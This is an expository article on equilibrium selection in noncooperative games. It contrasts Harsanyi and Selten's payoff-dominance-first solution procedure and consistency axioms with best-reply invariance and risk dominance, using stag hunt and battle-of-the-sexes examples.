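# Best-reply invariance against payoff dominance in choosing among equilibria

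## What does it mean to choose among equilibria by rule?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash introduced the concept around 1950 and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. Many games have several, and the definition does not favour one over another. Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that looks for grounds to choose among them.

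A *selection rule* is a function that assigns exactly one equilibrium to every game in some class. In the most ambitious attempt at one, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed criteria that pick out a single equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game, meaning any game whose players cannot make binding agreements. They wanted their rule to ignore irrelevant changes in how a game is described, and rational players to end up at the equilibrium that all of them prefer, where there is one. These two aims conflict even in games with two players and two strategies each.

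### A game with three equilibria

A game in *normal form* consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A payoff measures how much the player wants an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. A player who is unsure what the others will do picks a strategy with the highest expected payoff.

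In the game G(0), two players each choose between a and b. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

G(0) is the c = 0 case of a family of games G(c), in which each player loses an amount c whenever the other player chooses a.

Games of this shape are called stag hunts. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, connect them with a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must each decide whether to help hunt a stag or go after hares. Only the stag requires cooperation. Team production has the same structure when one worker's effort achieves nothing unless enough others also make an effort.

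A *best reply* is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what that player believes the others will do. Let p be the probability player 1 assigns to player 2 choosing a. Strategy a has an expected payoff of 4p, because it pays 4 if player 2 also chooses a and nothing otherwise. Strategy b has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. The two payoffs are equal when p = 2/3, so both strategies are best replies at that value. Above it only a is a best reply, and below it only b is. The same holds for player 2, since the game is symmetric. The map from beliefs to best replies is called the *best-reply correspondence*.

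In a *Nash equilibrium* every player's strategy is a best reply to what the others play. The pair (a, a) is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone gets 3 instead of 4. So is (b, b), where a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 2. The pairs in which the players differ are not equilibria, because the player on a gets 0 and could get 2 by switching to b.

There is one more equilibrium, in *mixed strategies*. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. It can describe a player who literally rolls dice or, as van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, another player's assessment of what this player will do. Suppose each player chooses a with probability 2/3. Each is then indifferent between a and b, so neither can gain by changing strategy, and the pair is an equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff is 4 × 2/3, or 8/3, which is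 well below 4 because the players fail to match four times in nine.

An equilibrium is *strict* if each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others' strategies, so any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. Both pure equilibria of G(0) are strict, but the mixed one is not. At a seminar on Nash's work during Nobel week in 1994, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi observed that each player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other best replies, which makes such equilibria potentially unstable. The serious candidates in G(0) are therefore (a, a) and (b, b).

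### The better equilibrium and the safer one

One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every player a higher payoff. In G(0), the equilibrium (a, a) payoff-dominates the other two because it gives each player 4, compared with 2 at (b, b) and 8/3 at the mixed equilibrium. Payoff dominance can also serve as an axiom, which requires a selection rule to choose any equilibrium that payoff-dominates all the others. The axiom is appealing because both players can see from the table that they prefer (a, a), and each knows that the other prefers it too, so they seem to have no reason to settle for half as much at (b, b).

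The opposing argument is that b is safer. A player who chooses b gets 3 if the other player chooses a and 2 otherwise, while a player who chooses a gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. A player should therefore choose a only if more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Player 1 may be less sure than that without thinking player 2 foolish, because she may suspect that player 2 has doubts about her. Harsanyi and Selten formalized this comparison of risks as *risk dominance*, which selects (b, b) in G(0).

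Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the point with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person, whom you cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium, and both do better than if they decline. Yet accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after talking it over. The example is perhaps more effective than it should be, because some of the hesitation comes from the fact that, for most people, losing $90,000 hurts more than nine times as much as gaining $10,000 pleases. The payoffs of G(0) already include such attitudes, and the threshold there is only two-thirds.

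The definition of equilibrium does not single out either (a, a) or (b, b), and neither do its stricter versions. Game theorists have proposed many refinements, which discard equilibria that depend, for instance, on threats nobody would carry out. Strict equilibria pass all the established tests, as van Damme and Carlsson point out, and (a, a) and (b, b) are both strict.

### Why a theory of rational play needs one answer

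Whether it is enough to report that G(0) has two good equilibria depends on what one wants from the concept of equilibrium. Nash's thesis contains two interpretations of it, which the speakers in Kuhn and colleagues discuss at length. In the "mass-action" interpretation, members of large populations play the same game repeatedly, learn from experience which strategies do well, and drift towards a stable pattern. Nobody needs a unique answer in that setting, since different histories may have led one population to settle on a and another on b.

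In the other interpretation, rational players who know a game's full structure play it just once, so they must rely on reasoning rather than experience. Nash asked what a rational prediction of their behaviour would look like, starting from the principle that it "should be unique". The players should also be able to work out the prediction themselves, and knowing it should not lead any of them to act against it. Eric van Damme, a game theorist at Tilburg and one of the speakers, concluded that if the justification of equilibrium relies on uniqueness, games with several equilibria are a problem for that justification.

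A theory of rational play that is common knowledge must prescribe an equilibrium, because otherwise some player gains by deviating from it. In G(0), for example, suppose the theory prescribes a for player 1 and b for player 2. Player 1, expecting b, does better by playing b too. Luce and Raiffa made this argument in 1957, and van Damme (1991) quotes them for it in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*.

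Now suppose the theory selects both (a, a) and (b, b). Each passes the test, but a player can't use the theory to predict what the other player will do. Player 1 may act on (a, a) and player 2 on (b, b). Both have then followed the theory, but the outcome is (a, b), which gives them payoffs of 0 and 3 and is not an equilibrium.

Van Damme works out what players can infer from knowing that they are all rational when there is no unique recommendation. They can eliminate every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief, then repeat this with the remaining strategies until no more can be eliminated. The strategies that remain are called *rationalizable*. In G(0), no strategy is eliminated, because a is the best reply for a player who expects a, and b is the best reply for a player who expects b. All four cells of the table remain possible, so rational players who know that they are all rational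 can still fail to coordinate unless they have some further shared ground.

A selection rule is one candidate for that shared ground. It works only if the players know it and expect one another to use it, so stating a good rule does not explain how people come to follow it. Van Damme separates three questions: which agreements enforce themselves, how players reach an agreement, and which agreement they are likely to reach.

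### What Harsanyi and Selten were after

Van Damme reconstructs Harsanyi and Selten's theory from three postulates about what a theory of rationality should deliver. Such a theory should recommend a unique strategy profile (one strategy for each player). The recommendation should be self-enforcing, meaning that no player wants to leave it if the others comply, so it must be a Nash equilibrium. And the theory should apply universally, so that the solution depends only on the mathematical structure of the game and not on the context in which it arises. Harsanyi and Selten called this last idea *endogenous expectations*.

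Uniqueness and self-enforcement are close to Nash's own principles. Endogenous expectations is a much stronger requirement, and it can leave both players worse off. For example, two players may want to make the same choice but disagree about which. If both play a, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1; if both play b, the payoffs are reversed; if they differ, both get 0. Payoff dominance can't choose between the pure equilibria, since neither is better for both players. In real life, custom, seniority or who went first last time might settle it, but a rule based only on the mathematics of the game can't use these. Because the game is symmetric, the solution has to treat the players alike. The only equilibrium that does so is the mixed one, in which each player chooses their own favourite with probability 3/4. Each player's expected payoff is then 3/4, less than the 1 that the disfavoured player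 gets at either pure equilibrium.

Earlier moves in the same encounter also count as context. Suppose player 1 may first choose between a sure payoff of 2 and playing the game just described. Player 2 might naturally reason that a player 1 who turns down 2 must be aiming for 3, and so respond with a. Harsanyi and Selten rule out this reasoning. On their view, the game that follows has the same solution as always, worth 3/4 to player 1, so player 1 should take the 2. If player 1 plays on anyway, player 2 must treat this as a mistake. Van Damme, who discusses a case of this kind, regards the two approaches as incompatible but each as coherent, and leaves readers to choose between them. Someone who wants a rule that strangers can apply without a shared past has a reason to side with Harsanyi and Selten, but that reason is weaker for people who do share one.

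### Harsanyi, Selten and the use of axioms

Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory gives no determinate solution for most kinds of game, and outlined a theory meant to give one for all of them. He and Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics with Nash, developed their joint theory in a series of working papers from Bielefeld. Harsanyi and Selten (1980), in *A non-cooperative solution theory with cooperative applications. Chapter 1*, gave a preliminary discussion under a title they later dropped. Harsanyi and Selten (1982), in *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games. Chapter 3*, examined the consequences of the properties they thought desirable in a solution. Their book followed in 1988.

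Their method owes much to Nash's treatment of bargaining. As Kuhn and colleagues recount, Nash began with four properties that a reasonable solution ought to have, rather than with a formula for how two bargainers should divide what is at stake. The solution should not depend on the units or the zero point of either player's utility scale. It should leave no way to make both players better off. Removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen anyway should not change it, and it should treat the two alike when their positions are alike. He then proved that the only solution with all four properties is the division that maximises the product of the players' utility gains over what each gets if the talks fail.

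An axiom here is a condition on a whole rule for choosing equilibria. Payoff dominance can be checked one game at a time: if one equilibrium is better for everybody than all the others, the rule must choose it. Nash's condition on utility scales instead requires two games that differ only in those scales to have matching solutions, without specifying what the solution to either game should be. Axioms of this second kind make a rule consistent, but a choice that seems harmless in one game then determines the choice in another, where it may seem much less reasonable. A list of axioms may be satisfied by many rules, by exactly one, or by none, in which case at least one axiom must be dropped.

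Anyone who writes such a list needs a general rule for which changes in a game's description should leave the solution alone. If we swap the labels a and b throughout G(0), the solution should surely swap its labels and otherwise stay the same. If we double all of player 1's payoffs, it is hard to see why anyone should act differently. The answer is less clear if a third party fines each player one unit whenever the *other* player chooses a. Neither player can affect their own fine, but the fines lower both players' payoffs at (a, a) and leave their payoffs at (b, b) unchanged. A selection rule has to settle whether this change should matter to a rational player or only changes how the game is written down.

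## Which invariance and consistency axioms did Harsanyi and Selten require?

The axioms that Harsanyi and Selten imposed on their solution concern relabelling a game and solving it part by part. None of their invariance axioms requires the same solution in G(0) and G(1). G(1) is G(0) with each player fined one unit whenever the other chooses a. In G(1), each player gets 3 if both play a and 2 if both play b. If they differ, the player on a gets 0 and the player on b gets 2.

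### Renaming and rescaling

Two games are *isomorphic* if renaming the players and their strategies and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one game into the other. The rescaling must be a *positive linear transformation*, which multiplies all of a player's payoffs by one positive number and adds one constant to each. *Isomorphism invariance* requires isomorphic games to have the same solution apart from the names.

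Harsanyi and Selten assumed that the solution depends only on the mathematical structure of a game, so names should not matter. There is also a practical reason to ignore names. Mitzkewitz (2018), in *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*, describes their theory as the advice of an outside expert whom the players may consult independently. Two players might well list their options in a different order or under different names, and if the advice varied with the labels, the expert could send them to different equilibria.

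Rescaling needs a separate argument. Payoffs represent how much a player wants each outcome compared with the others, and with gambles among them. They have no natural zero or unit, so changing either is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose we double player 1's payoffs in G(0) and add 5. She then gets 13 if both play a, 9 if both play b, 5 if only she plays a, and 11 if only she plays b. If she expects player 2 to choose a with probability p, strategy a is worth 5 + 8p and strategy b is worth 9 + 2p. These are equal at p = 2/3, as before, and she still prefers (a, a) to (b, b).

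The fine in G(1) is an *opponent-dependent shift*, an amount added to a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do. It is not a rescaling of this kind, because it lowers a player's payoffs only where the other player chooses a. No combination of renaming and rescaling can turn G(0) into G(1), because each player has four different payoffs in G(0) but only three in G(1).

### Symmetric games get symmetric solutions

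Isomorphism invariance has its strongest effect on games that are isomorphic to themselves. The standard example is the earlier game of two players who want to match but prefer different choices, known as the battle of the sexes:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Swapping the names of the two players and, at the same time, the names a and b leaves the table unchanged. Such a mapping of a game onto itself is an *automorphism*, which Harsanyi and Selten define in section 3.4 of their book. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* cites that section for the concept.

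Suppose a rule selects (a, a). By isomorphism invariance, it must select (b, b) in the renamed game, because the renaming turns a into b. But the renamed game is the original game, so the rule would have to select both equilibria in the same game, and a selection rule selects only one. The same argument excludes (b, b). It does not exclude the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player 3/4, because the renaming turns each player's strategy into the other's.

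A selection rule can always choose an equilibrium that respects all the symmetries of a finite game, because Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one.

Invariance to rescaling also prevents a rule from weighing one player's gains against the other's. If player 1's payoffs are multiplied by ten, the pure equilibria give (30, 1) and (10, 3). A rule that maximised the sum of payoffs would then pick (a, a), whose total is 31 rather than 13. Isomorphism invariance requires the solution to remain the mixed equilibrium, because only player 1's units have changed.

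The axiom is harder to accept when the players have no conflict of interest. Suppose each chooses a or b, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Swapping a and b for both players leaves this game unchanged, so the axiom only allows the solution in which both choose each option with probability 1/2, and they fail to match half the time. Real people often do better because one option stands out, perhaps for being listed first. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, formalize this by representing the information in a game's presentation, which they call a frame, as a symmetry structure that has to be consistent with the payoffs. A frame in which one option stands out breaks a symmetry in the payoffs, but Harsanyi and Selten's solution ignores frames.

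The order of moves can also break a symmetry. *The canonical extensive form* discusses a symmetric game with equilibria (C, C) and (S, S), written as two sequential games that differ in who moves first. The paper predicts that (C, C) is more likely when player 1 is known to move first, and cites experiments by Rapoport in support. Under Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the order makes no difference unless the later player learns something about the earlier choice.

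These symmetry arguments depend on exact ties. If we raise player 1's payoff at (a, a) in the battle of the sexes from 3 to 3.1, renaming and rescaling can no longer map the game onto itself. Neither pure equilibrium is better for both players, so Harsanyi and Selten's theory uses risk dominance. It compares the products of the players' deviation losses, which are what each player loses by unilaterally deviating from an equilibrium. The product is 3.1 × 1 at (a, a) and 1 × 3 at (b, b), so the theory selects (a, a). A change of 0.1 in one payoff therefore raises player 1's expected payoff from 0.75 to 3.1 and player 2's from 0.75 to 1.

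### Solving a game through its subgames

The remaining axioms connect the solution of a game to the solutions of its parts. A *subgame* is a part of a sequential game that begins at a point all players recognise when they reach it and that forms a complete game in itself. *Subgame consistency* requires the solution of the whole game to prescribe, in each subgame, the solution that subgame would have on its own. *Truncation consistency* requires that replacing a subgame with the payoffs of its solution leaves the rest of the solution unchanged.

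Two players choose simultaneously between a and b. If both choose a, each gets 3.25 and they then play the battle of the sexes. Every other combination ends the game with the payoffs of G(0). Subgame consistency requires them to play the battle of the sexes as they would on its own, so it is worth 0.75 to each. Truncation consistency then lets us replace the second stage with that value, so that (a, a) gives each player 3.25 + 0.75 = 4. The first stage is now identical to G(0), so the players must choose as they would in G(0). A rule that selected (a, a) in G(0) and (b, b) in the longer game would violate truncation consistency, even if it satisfied subgame consistency.

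The reason for subgame consistency is that players who have reached a subgame can no longer affect anything outside it. Their remaining decisions form a game with its own payoffs, and a theory that depends only on mathematical structure should give that game the same solution it would have on its own. The axiom also makes the theory easier to apply, because a subgame's solution can be reused in larger games. Mitzkewitz solves a class of small signalling games, in which an informed player's action may reveal something to an uninformed one, partly because they occur inside larger economic models. Subgame consistency lets others use his solutions in those models without solving the small games again.

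Advocates of forward induction deny that the past is irrelevant. They argue that a player 1 who turns down a sure 2 must be aiming for 3. Van Damme shows that this reasoning is incompatible with a unique solution, because it leads to (a, a) when player 1 has the outside option and to (b, b) when player 2 has it. A theory that selects one solution for the battle of the sexes regardless of what came before cannot give both answers, so advocates of forward induction have to allow several solutions and choose among them by context. Harsanyi and Selten kept the requirement of a unique solution and rejected forward induction.

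### The standard form

To apply these axioms, Harsanyi and Selten needed a way to represent games that did not reintroduce forward induction. In the normal form, each player chooses a complete plan for the whole game at once. When player 1 can either take a payoff of 2 or play the battle of the sexes, one of her plans is "play on, then choose b". That plan gives her at most 1, so taking the 2 is better whatever player 2 does. If player 2 discards the plan as irrational, he concludes that a player 1 who plays on will choose a, which is the inference that Harsanyi and Selten reject.

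Harsanyi and Selten worked instead with the *standard form*, the subject of their *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games. Chapter 2* (1980). In this form, every information set, meaning a situation in which a player may have to choose, has its own *agent*, who makes the choice there and receives that player's payoffs. In the example, player 1 has two agents. One decides whether to take the 2, and the other chooses between a and b if the game continues. For the second agent, b is the best reply if player 2 plays b, so there are no grounds to discard it.

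The standard form also records which agents belong to the same player. According to van Damme, Harsanyi and Selten used separate agents to ensure that choices are sensible at every information set, including those that players reach only by mistake, and they recorded which agents share a player so that the theory could give those agents the same expectations about the opponents. If each agent were an independent player, two agents of player 1 might hold different beliefs about what player 2 will do.

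### Cells

Some groups of players can ignore the rest even though the game contains no subgame. Harsanyi and Selten call such a group a *cell* and extend the consistency axioms to it.

In van Damme's formal statement, let v(s) be an insider's payoff from the insiders' choices s when every outsider picks each action with equal probability, and let vₜ(s) be the same insider's payoff when the outsiders play t. The group is a cell if, for every t and every insider,

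vₜ(s) = α(t) · v(s) + β(t), with α(t) > 0.

The numbers α(t) and β(t) may differ between insiders and may vary with the outsiders' choices but not with the insiders' choices, so outsiders can affect the insiders' payoffs only by a positive linear transformation. *Cell consistency* requires the solution to give the members of a cell the choices they would make if the cell were a game by itself. The outsiders then play the solution of the game that remains when the insiders' choices are fixed, which extends truncation consistency in the same way.

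Suppose players 1 and 2 play G(0) while player 3 chooses between L and R. Players 1 and 2 get their usual payoffs under L, and under R their payoffs are doubled and increased by 1. If player 3 chose L and R with equal probability, a payoff of u in G(0) would become v = 1.5u + 0.5. The payoff is u = (2/3)v − 1/3 under L and 2u + 1 = (4/3)v + 1/3 under R. Both are increasing linear functions of v, so players 1 and 2 form a cell. Player 3 always gets 2 from L, and gets 5 from R if players 1 and 2 both play a and 0 otherwise. Cell consistency requires solving G(0) first. Player 3 then chooses R if the solution is (a, a) and L if it is (b, b).

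Subgames become cells once the theory allows for mistakes. In the example where player 1 chooses between a sure 2 and the battle of the sexes, let q be the probability that she plays on and u her payoff in the battle of the sexes. Her overall payoff is then 2(1 − q) + qu. With q = 1/2 this is v = 1 + u/2, and for any other q it equals 2q · v + 2 − 4q. The multiplier α is therefore 2q, which is positive only if there is some chance that she plays on. If q were 0, no choice in the battle of the sexes would affect anyone's payoff. Harsanyi and Selten avoid this by assuming that every agent makes each choice with at least a small probability ε. Every subgame is then a cell, and cell consistency includes backward induction, the method of solving a sequential game from its end.

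The exact wording of the condition matters for the fines in G(1). Mitzkewitz describes a cell more loosely, as a group whose best replies do not depend on anyone outside it. Suppose player 3 decides whether the fine is in force, so that the other two face G(0) or G(1). In both games each of them should play a only if at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Players 1 and 2 are then a cell by the looser description but not by the formal condition, because no positive linear transformation connects the two games. The formal condition is safer for a theory that compares equilibria by their payoffs, because a positive linear transformation never changes which of two equilibria a player prefers, whereas a change that merely preserves best replies may do so.

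### The solution procedure

Harsanyi and Selten (1984), in *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games. Chapter 5*, combined these ideas into a solution concept that reduces a game to smaller ones and then chooses among the remaining equilibria.

1. **Perturb the game.** Write it in standard form and let every agent take each available action with at least probability ε. Solve this perturbed game by the steps below, and take the limit of the solutions as ε goes to zero. The mistakes make every subgame a cell.
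2. **Decompose it.** Find the elementary cells, which contain no smaller cell, and solve each by itself. Then fix the choices of their members and solve the rest. This step carries out cell consistency, and with it subgame and truncation consistency.
3. **Reduce what remains.** Remove every *inferior* action, meaning one for which some other action is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to further beliefs as well. If everyone is indifferent among several actions of an agent, replace them by a mixture with equal probabilities. Isomorphism invariance requires equal treatment here, since swapping the names of such actions leaves the game unchanged. A game that has become decomposable goes back to step 2.
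4. **Find the candidates.** A *formation* is a set of actions for each agent that contains all the best replies to any belief confined to the set. Each strict equilibrium is a formation by itself. The solutions of the smallest formations are the first candidates. For formations larger than a single equilibrium, the theory uses the tracing procedure, which gradually adjusts the players' initial beliefs until they reach an equilibrium.
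5. **Compare the candidates.** If one candidate payoff-dominates another, it wins. Risk dominance decides only where payoff dominance does not. If several candidates remain tied, the tracing procedure replaces them with a single equilibrium, starting from the average of the tied strategies.

Most of these steps leave G(0) unchanged. Neither player is a cell, because whether a or b is better depends on what the other player does. Neither action is inferior, since each is the only best reply to some beliefs. The candidates are (a, a) and (b, b). Risk dominance favours (b, b), but payoff dominance takes precedence, so the solution is (a, a). In the battle of the sexes, the candidates are again the two pure equilibria, but neither is better for both players and the products of the deviation losses are equal. Averaging the two equilibria gives each player an even chance of choosing a or b. Mitzkewitz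 reports that the tracing procedure, starting from these probabilities, leads to the mixed equilibrium, which isomorphism invariance requires.

Payoff dominance ranks above risk dominance but has no priority over the consistency axioms. The theory compares payoffs only after it has decomposed the game into cells and settled on a list of candidate equilibria. An equilibrium of the whole game that every player would prefer may be excluded before this comparison because its parts are not the solutions of the cells they belong to.

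The perturbation gives each action the same small probability of being played by mistake, so listing an action twice in the description of a game doubles the probability of that mistake. Van Damme gives a game in which duplicating one of player 1's actions leads player 2 to one choice, and duplicating a different action leads player 2 to the other. Isomorphism invariance does not exclude this, since it covers renamed actions but not duplicated ones, but the result is odd for a theory meant to ignore irrelevant changes in a game's description. Van Damme also notes that an action dominated in the original game may no longer be dominated once mistakes are possible, so the solution can contain dominated strategies. Harsanyi and Selten did not discuss in their book whether the limit in step 1 always exists. They referred readers to an unpublished paper from 1977, which suggests that there should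 be no difficulty.

The procedure is also laborious. The signalling games that Mitzkewitz solved are probably the simplest of their kind, with two types of sender, two actions for each type, and a receiver with two responses. Solving them still took a long series of case distinctions, and he omitted the exceptional cases for lack of space. Silva (2019), in *Essays on Equilibrium Selection and Game Theory*, calls the method long and complicated and the choice of the tracing procedure rather arbitrary. He also notes that risk dominance need not be transitive, so one candidate may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Step 5 can handle such a cycle by treating the candidates as tied, but the answer then depends more on the tracing procedure than on any axiom about which equilibrium is best.

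### What they required only of risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten did not expect the solution as a whole to satisfy every reasonable property, and they also gave separate axioms for risk dominance in games with two players, two strategies each and two strict equilibria. Van Damme lists four. First, either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or the two are tied. Second, they are tied if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria. Third, the comparison depends only on best replies. Fourth, by *payoff monotonicity*, if an equilibrium is not risk-dominated, raising one player's payoff there while keeping all other payoffs the same makes it risk-dominant.

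Van Damme does not list payoff monotonicity among the requirements for the solution as a whole, but the solution satisfies it in these small games. Suppose the procedure selects (a, a), and we then raise one player's payoff there. If (a, a) was better for both players, it still is. If neither equilibrium was better for both, the change does not make (b, b) better for both, and it increases the product of the deviation losses at (a, a). In both cases, (a, a) remains the solution.

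Harsanyi and Selten's solution as a whole is not best-reply invariant, because it applies payoff dominance before risk dominance. Two games can have identical best replies and still differ in which equilibrium both players prefer.

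## What does best-reply invariance demand, and which rule follows from it?

*Best-reply invariance* requires a selection rule to give two games the same solution whenever they have the same players, strategies and best-reply correspondence. Isomorphism invariance covers games that differ only in the names of players or strategies. In 2×2 games with two strict equilibria, risk dominance is the only way of comparing the equilibria that satisfies best-reply invariance, isomorphism invariance and payoff monotonicity.

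### The case for looking only at best replies

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will choose a with probability 0.8. In G(0), her expected payoff is 3.2 from a and 2.8 from b. In G(1), where she loses one unit whenever player 2 chooses a, it is 2.4 from a and 2 from b. Her expected loss is 0.8 whichever strategy she chooses, so a is better by 0.4 in both games. She would rather play G(0) than G(1), but she can only choose between a and b.

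The same reasoning works for any other belief. A player who maximises expected payoff compares her own strategies, given what she believes the other players will do. The best-reply correspondence gives the strategies that do best at each belief, and nothing else in the payoff table affects her choice.

This settles what a player does once she has a belief, but a selection rule must also settle what she should believe, so the axiom needs a further argument. Player 1 forms her belief by working out what player 2 will do. He is also a maximiser, so his choice depends on his own best replies and his beliefs about her. If the players reason about each other only as maximisers, payoffs affect their reasoning only through best replies, however many steps it has. This argument is less secure than the one about a single choice, because it assumes that player 2's preference for one equilibrium over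 another gives player 1 no evidence about what he will do. An advocate of payoff dominance would deny that assumption.

Game theorists outside the Harsanyi and Selten tradition have also adopted the axiom. Van Damme traces it to Kohlberg and Mertens, who in the 1980s treated a game as a collection of one-person decision problems that the players face at the same time. Mertens formulated it for *admissible* best replies, which remain optimal under some beliefs that are arbitrarily close to the player's own and give every strategy of the opponents positive probability. In 2×2 games with two strict equilibria, every best reply is admissible, so the two formulations agree. Kohlberg and Mertens were looking for sets of equilibria that are robust to small changes in the game, and they let a game have several such sets. In G(0), (a, a) and (b, b) are each such a set, so their theory could satisfy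 best-reply invariance without choosing between them.

### Changes that leave best replies alone

Take any player in any game. Multiply all of her payoffs by a positive number w, then add an amount q(t) that depends only on the strategies t that the other players choose:

new payoff = w · (old payoff) + q(t).

Whatever she believes about t, the expected value of q(t) is the same for all of her strategies, so the difference in expected payoff between any two of them is w times what it was before. The sign of that difference stays the same, and so do her best replies.

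If q(t) is the same for every t, the change is a positive linear transformation, which a rule must already ignore to satisfy isomorphism invariance. If w is 1, the change is an opponent-dependent shift. Tewolde and Conitzer give an example of each in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*. Player 1's best replies stay the same if we multiply her payoffs by 5, or if we add 10 dollars to her payoff in every outcome where player 2 plays his third strategy.

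The games G(c) differ from one another only by shifts of this kind. If a player believes that the other will choose a with probability p, the advantage of a over b is

(4 − c)p − [(3 − c)p + 2(1 − p)] = 3p − 2.

The fine c cancels, so every game in the family has the same best replies, with indifference at p = 2/3. Best-reply invariance requires the same solution for all of them.

Two games can have the same equilibria but different best replies. Tewolde and Conitzer compare the prisoner's dilemma with the quality game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. The quality game is the same except that player 2 gets 1 instead of 3 if he defects while player 1 cooperates. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in both games, but player 2's best reply to cooperation is to defect in the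 prisoner's dilemma and to cooperate in the quality game.

### Two numbers describe a 2×2 game

In a 2×2 game where (a, a) and (b, b) are both strict equilibria, player 1's best replies depend on her deviation losses, d₁(a) at (a, a) and d₁(b) at (b, b). If she believes that player 2 will choose a with probability p, the advantage of a over b is p · d₁(a) − (1 − p) · d₁(b). This is zero at

r₁ = d₁(b) / (d₁(a) + d₁(b)).

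Player 1's only best reply is a above r₁ and b below it. Player 2 has a corresponding threshold r₂. In G(0) the deviation losses are 4 − 3 = 1 at (a, a) and 2 − 0 = 2 at (b, b), so both thresholds are 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

Two games of this kind therefore have the same best-reply correspondence exactly when they have the same thresholds r₁ and r₂. A rule that satisfies best-reply invariance can depend on the eight payoffs only through these two numbers.

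For example, suppose player 1 gets 7 if both choose a, 5 if both choose b, 1 if only she chooses a, and 5 if only player 2 chooses a. Her deviation losses are 2 and 4, which give the same threshold as in G(0). These payoffs are those of G(0) doubled, minus 1 where player 2 chooses a and plus 1 where he chooses b. Two games with the same thresholds can always be converted into each other this way. A threshold fixes the ratio between a player's deviation losses, so multiplying her payoffs by the right number makes both losses match. Adding a number that depends only on her opponent's choice then removes any remaining difference.

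The thresholds also appear in the mixed equilibrium. Each player chooses a with the probability that makes the other indifferent, so player 1 plays a with probability r₂ and player 2 with probability r₁. Two games in this class have the same best replies exactly when they have the same three equilibria, unlike in the comparison between the prisoner's dilemma and the quality game.

### Larger games

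With more than two strategies, rescaling and opponent-dependent shifts are no longer the only changes that preserve best replies. Morris and Ui (2002), in *Best Response Equivalence*, give an example with two players, three strategies each and two positive numbers x and y. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only the payoffs of the player who chooses the row:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
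|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | x | −x | −2x |
| **Play 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Play 3** | −2y | −y | y |

Let π₁, π₂ and π₃ be the probabilities that a player assigns to the other player's strategies. Strategy 1 is at least as good as strategy 2 if π₁ ≥ π₂ + 2π₃, and strategy 3 is at least as good as strategy 2 if π₃ ≥ π₂ + 2π₁. Neither condition contains x or y, and no belief satisfies both, so if strategy 1 or strategy 3 beats strategy 2, it also beats the other. Changing x and y can reverse the ranking of strategies 1 and 3, but only at beliefs where strategy 2 is the best choice. For instance, if the player thinks the other's three strategies are equally likely, strategy 1 has an expected payoff of −2x/3 and strategy 3 has one of −2y/3, both less than the 0 she gets from strategy 2.

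Morris and Ui prove that, for almost all payoffs, two games have the same best replies if and only if they meet two conditions for every player. The same pairs of strategies must tie as best replies at some belief, and for each such pair, the payoff differences in one game must be a positive multiple of those in the other. The multiple may vary from pair to pair. In the example, it is x for strategies 1 and 2 and y for strategies 2 and 3. Strategies 1 and 3 never tie as best replies, so the result places no condition on that pair.

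If every pair of a player's strategies ties somewhere, the multiples generally have to be equal, so only rescaling and opponent-dependent shifts remain. If the strategies instead have a natural order, such as levels of effort, and each further step brings a smaller gain, there is more freedom. As long as no level is dominated, one can multiply the gain from each step by a different positive factor without changing best replies.

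Best-reply invariance is more demanding in larger games than the example of the fines suggests. When x and y are both 1, swapping the names 1 and 3 leaves the game unchanged, so isomorphism invariance requires an equilibrium in which strategies 1 and 3 are equally likely. The only such equilibrium is the one where both players choose 2. Best-reply invariance then requires the same solution when x = 1 and y = 100, even though each player gets 0 when both choose 2 and would get 100 if both chose 3. Someone who agrees that an unavoidable fine is irrelevant may still object to this, and could adopt a weaker axiom that covers only rescaling and opponent-dependent shifts. In 2×2 games with two strict equilibria, that axiom is equivalent to best-reply invariance.

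Tewolde and Conitzer ask which payoff transformations preserve best replies in every game of a given size. They consider transformations that replace each payoff with a function of that payoff alone. The function may differ across cells and players and need not be continuous. They prove that only combinations of rescaling and opponent-dependent shifts preserve best replies in every game, and that only these combinations preserve the set of Nash equilibria in every game.

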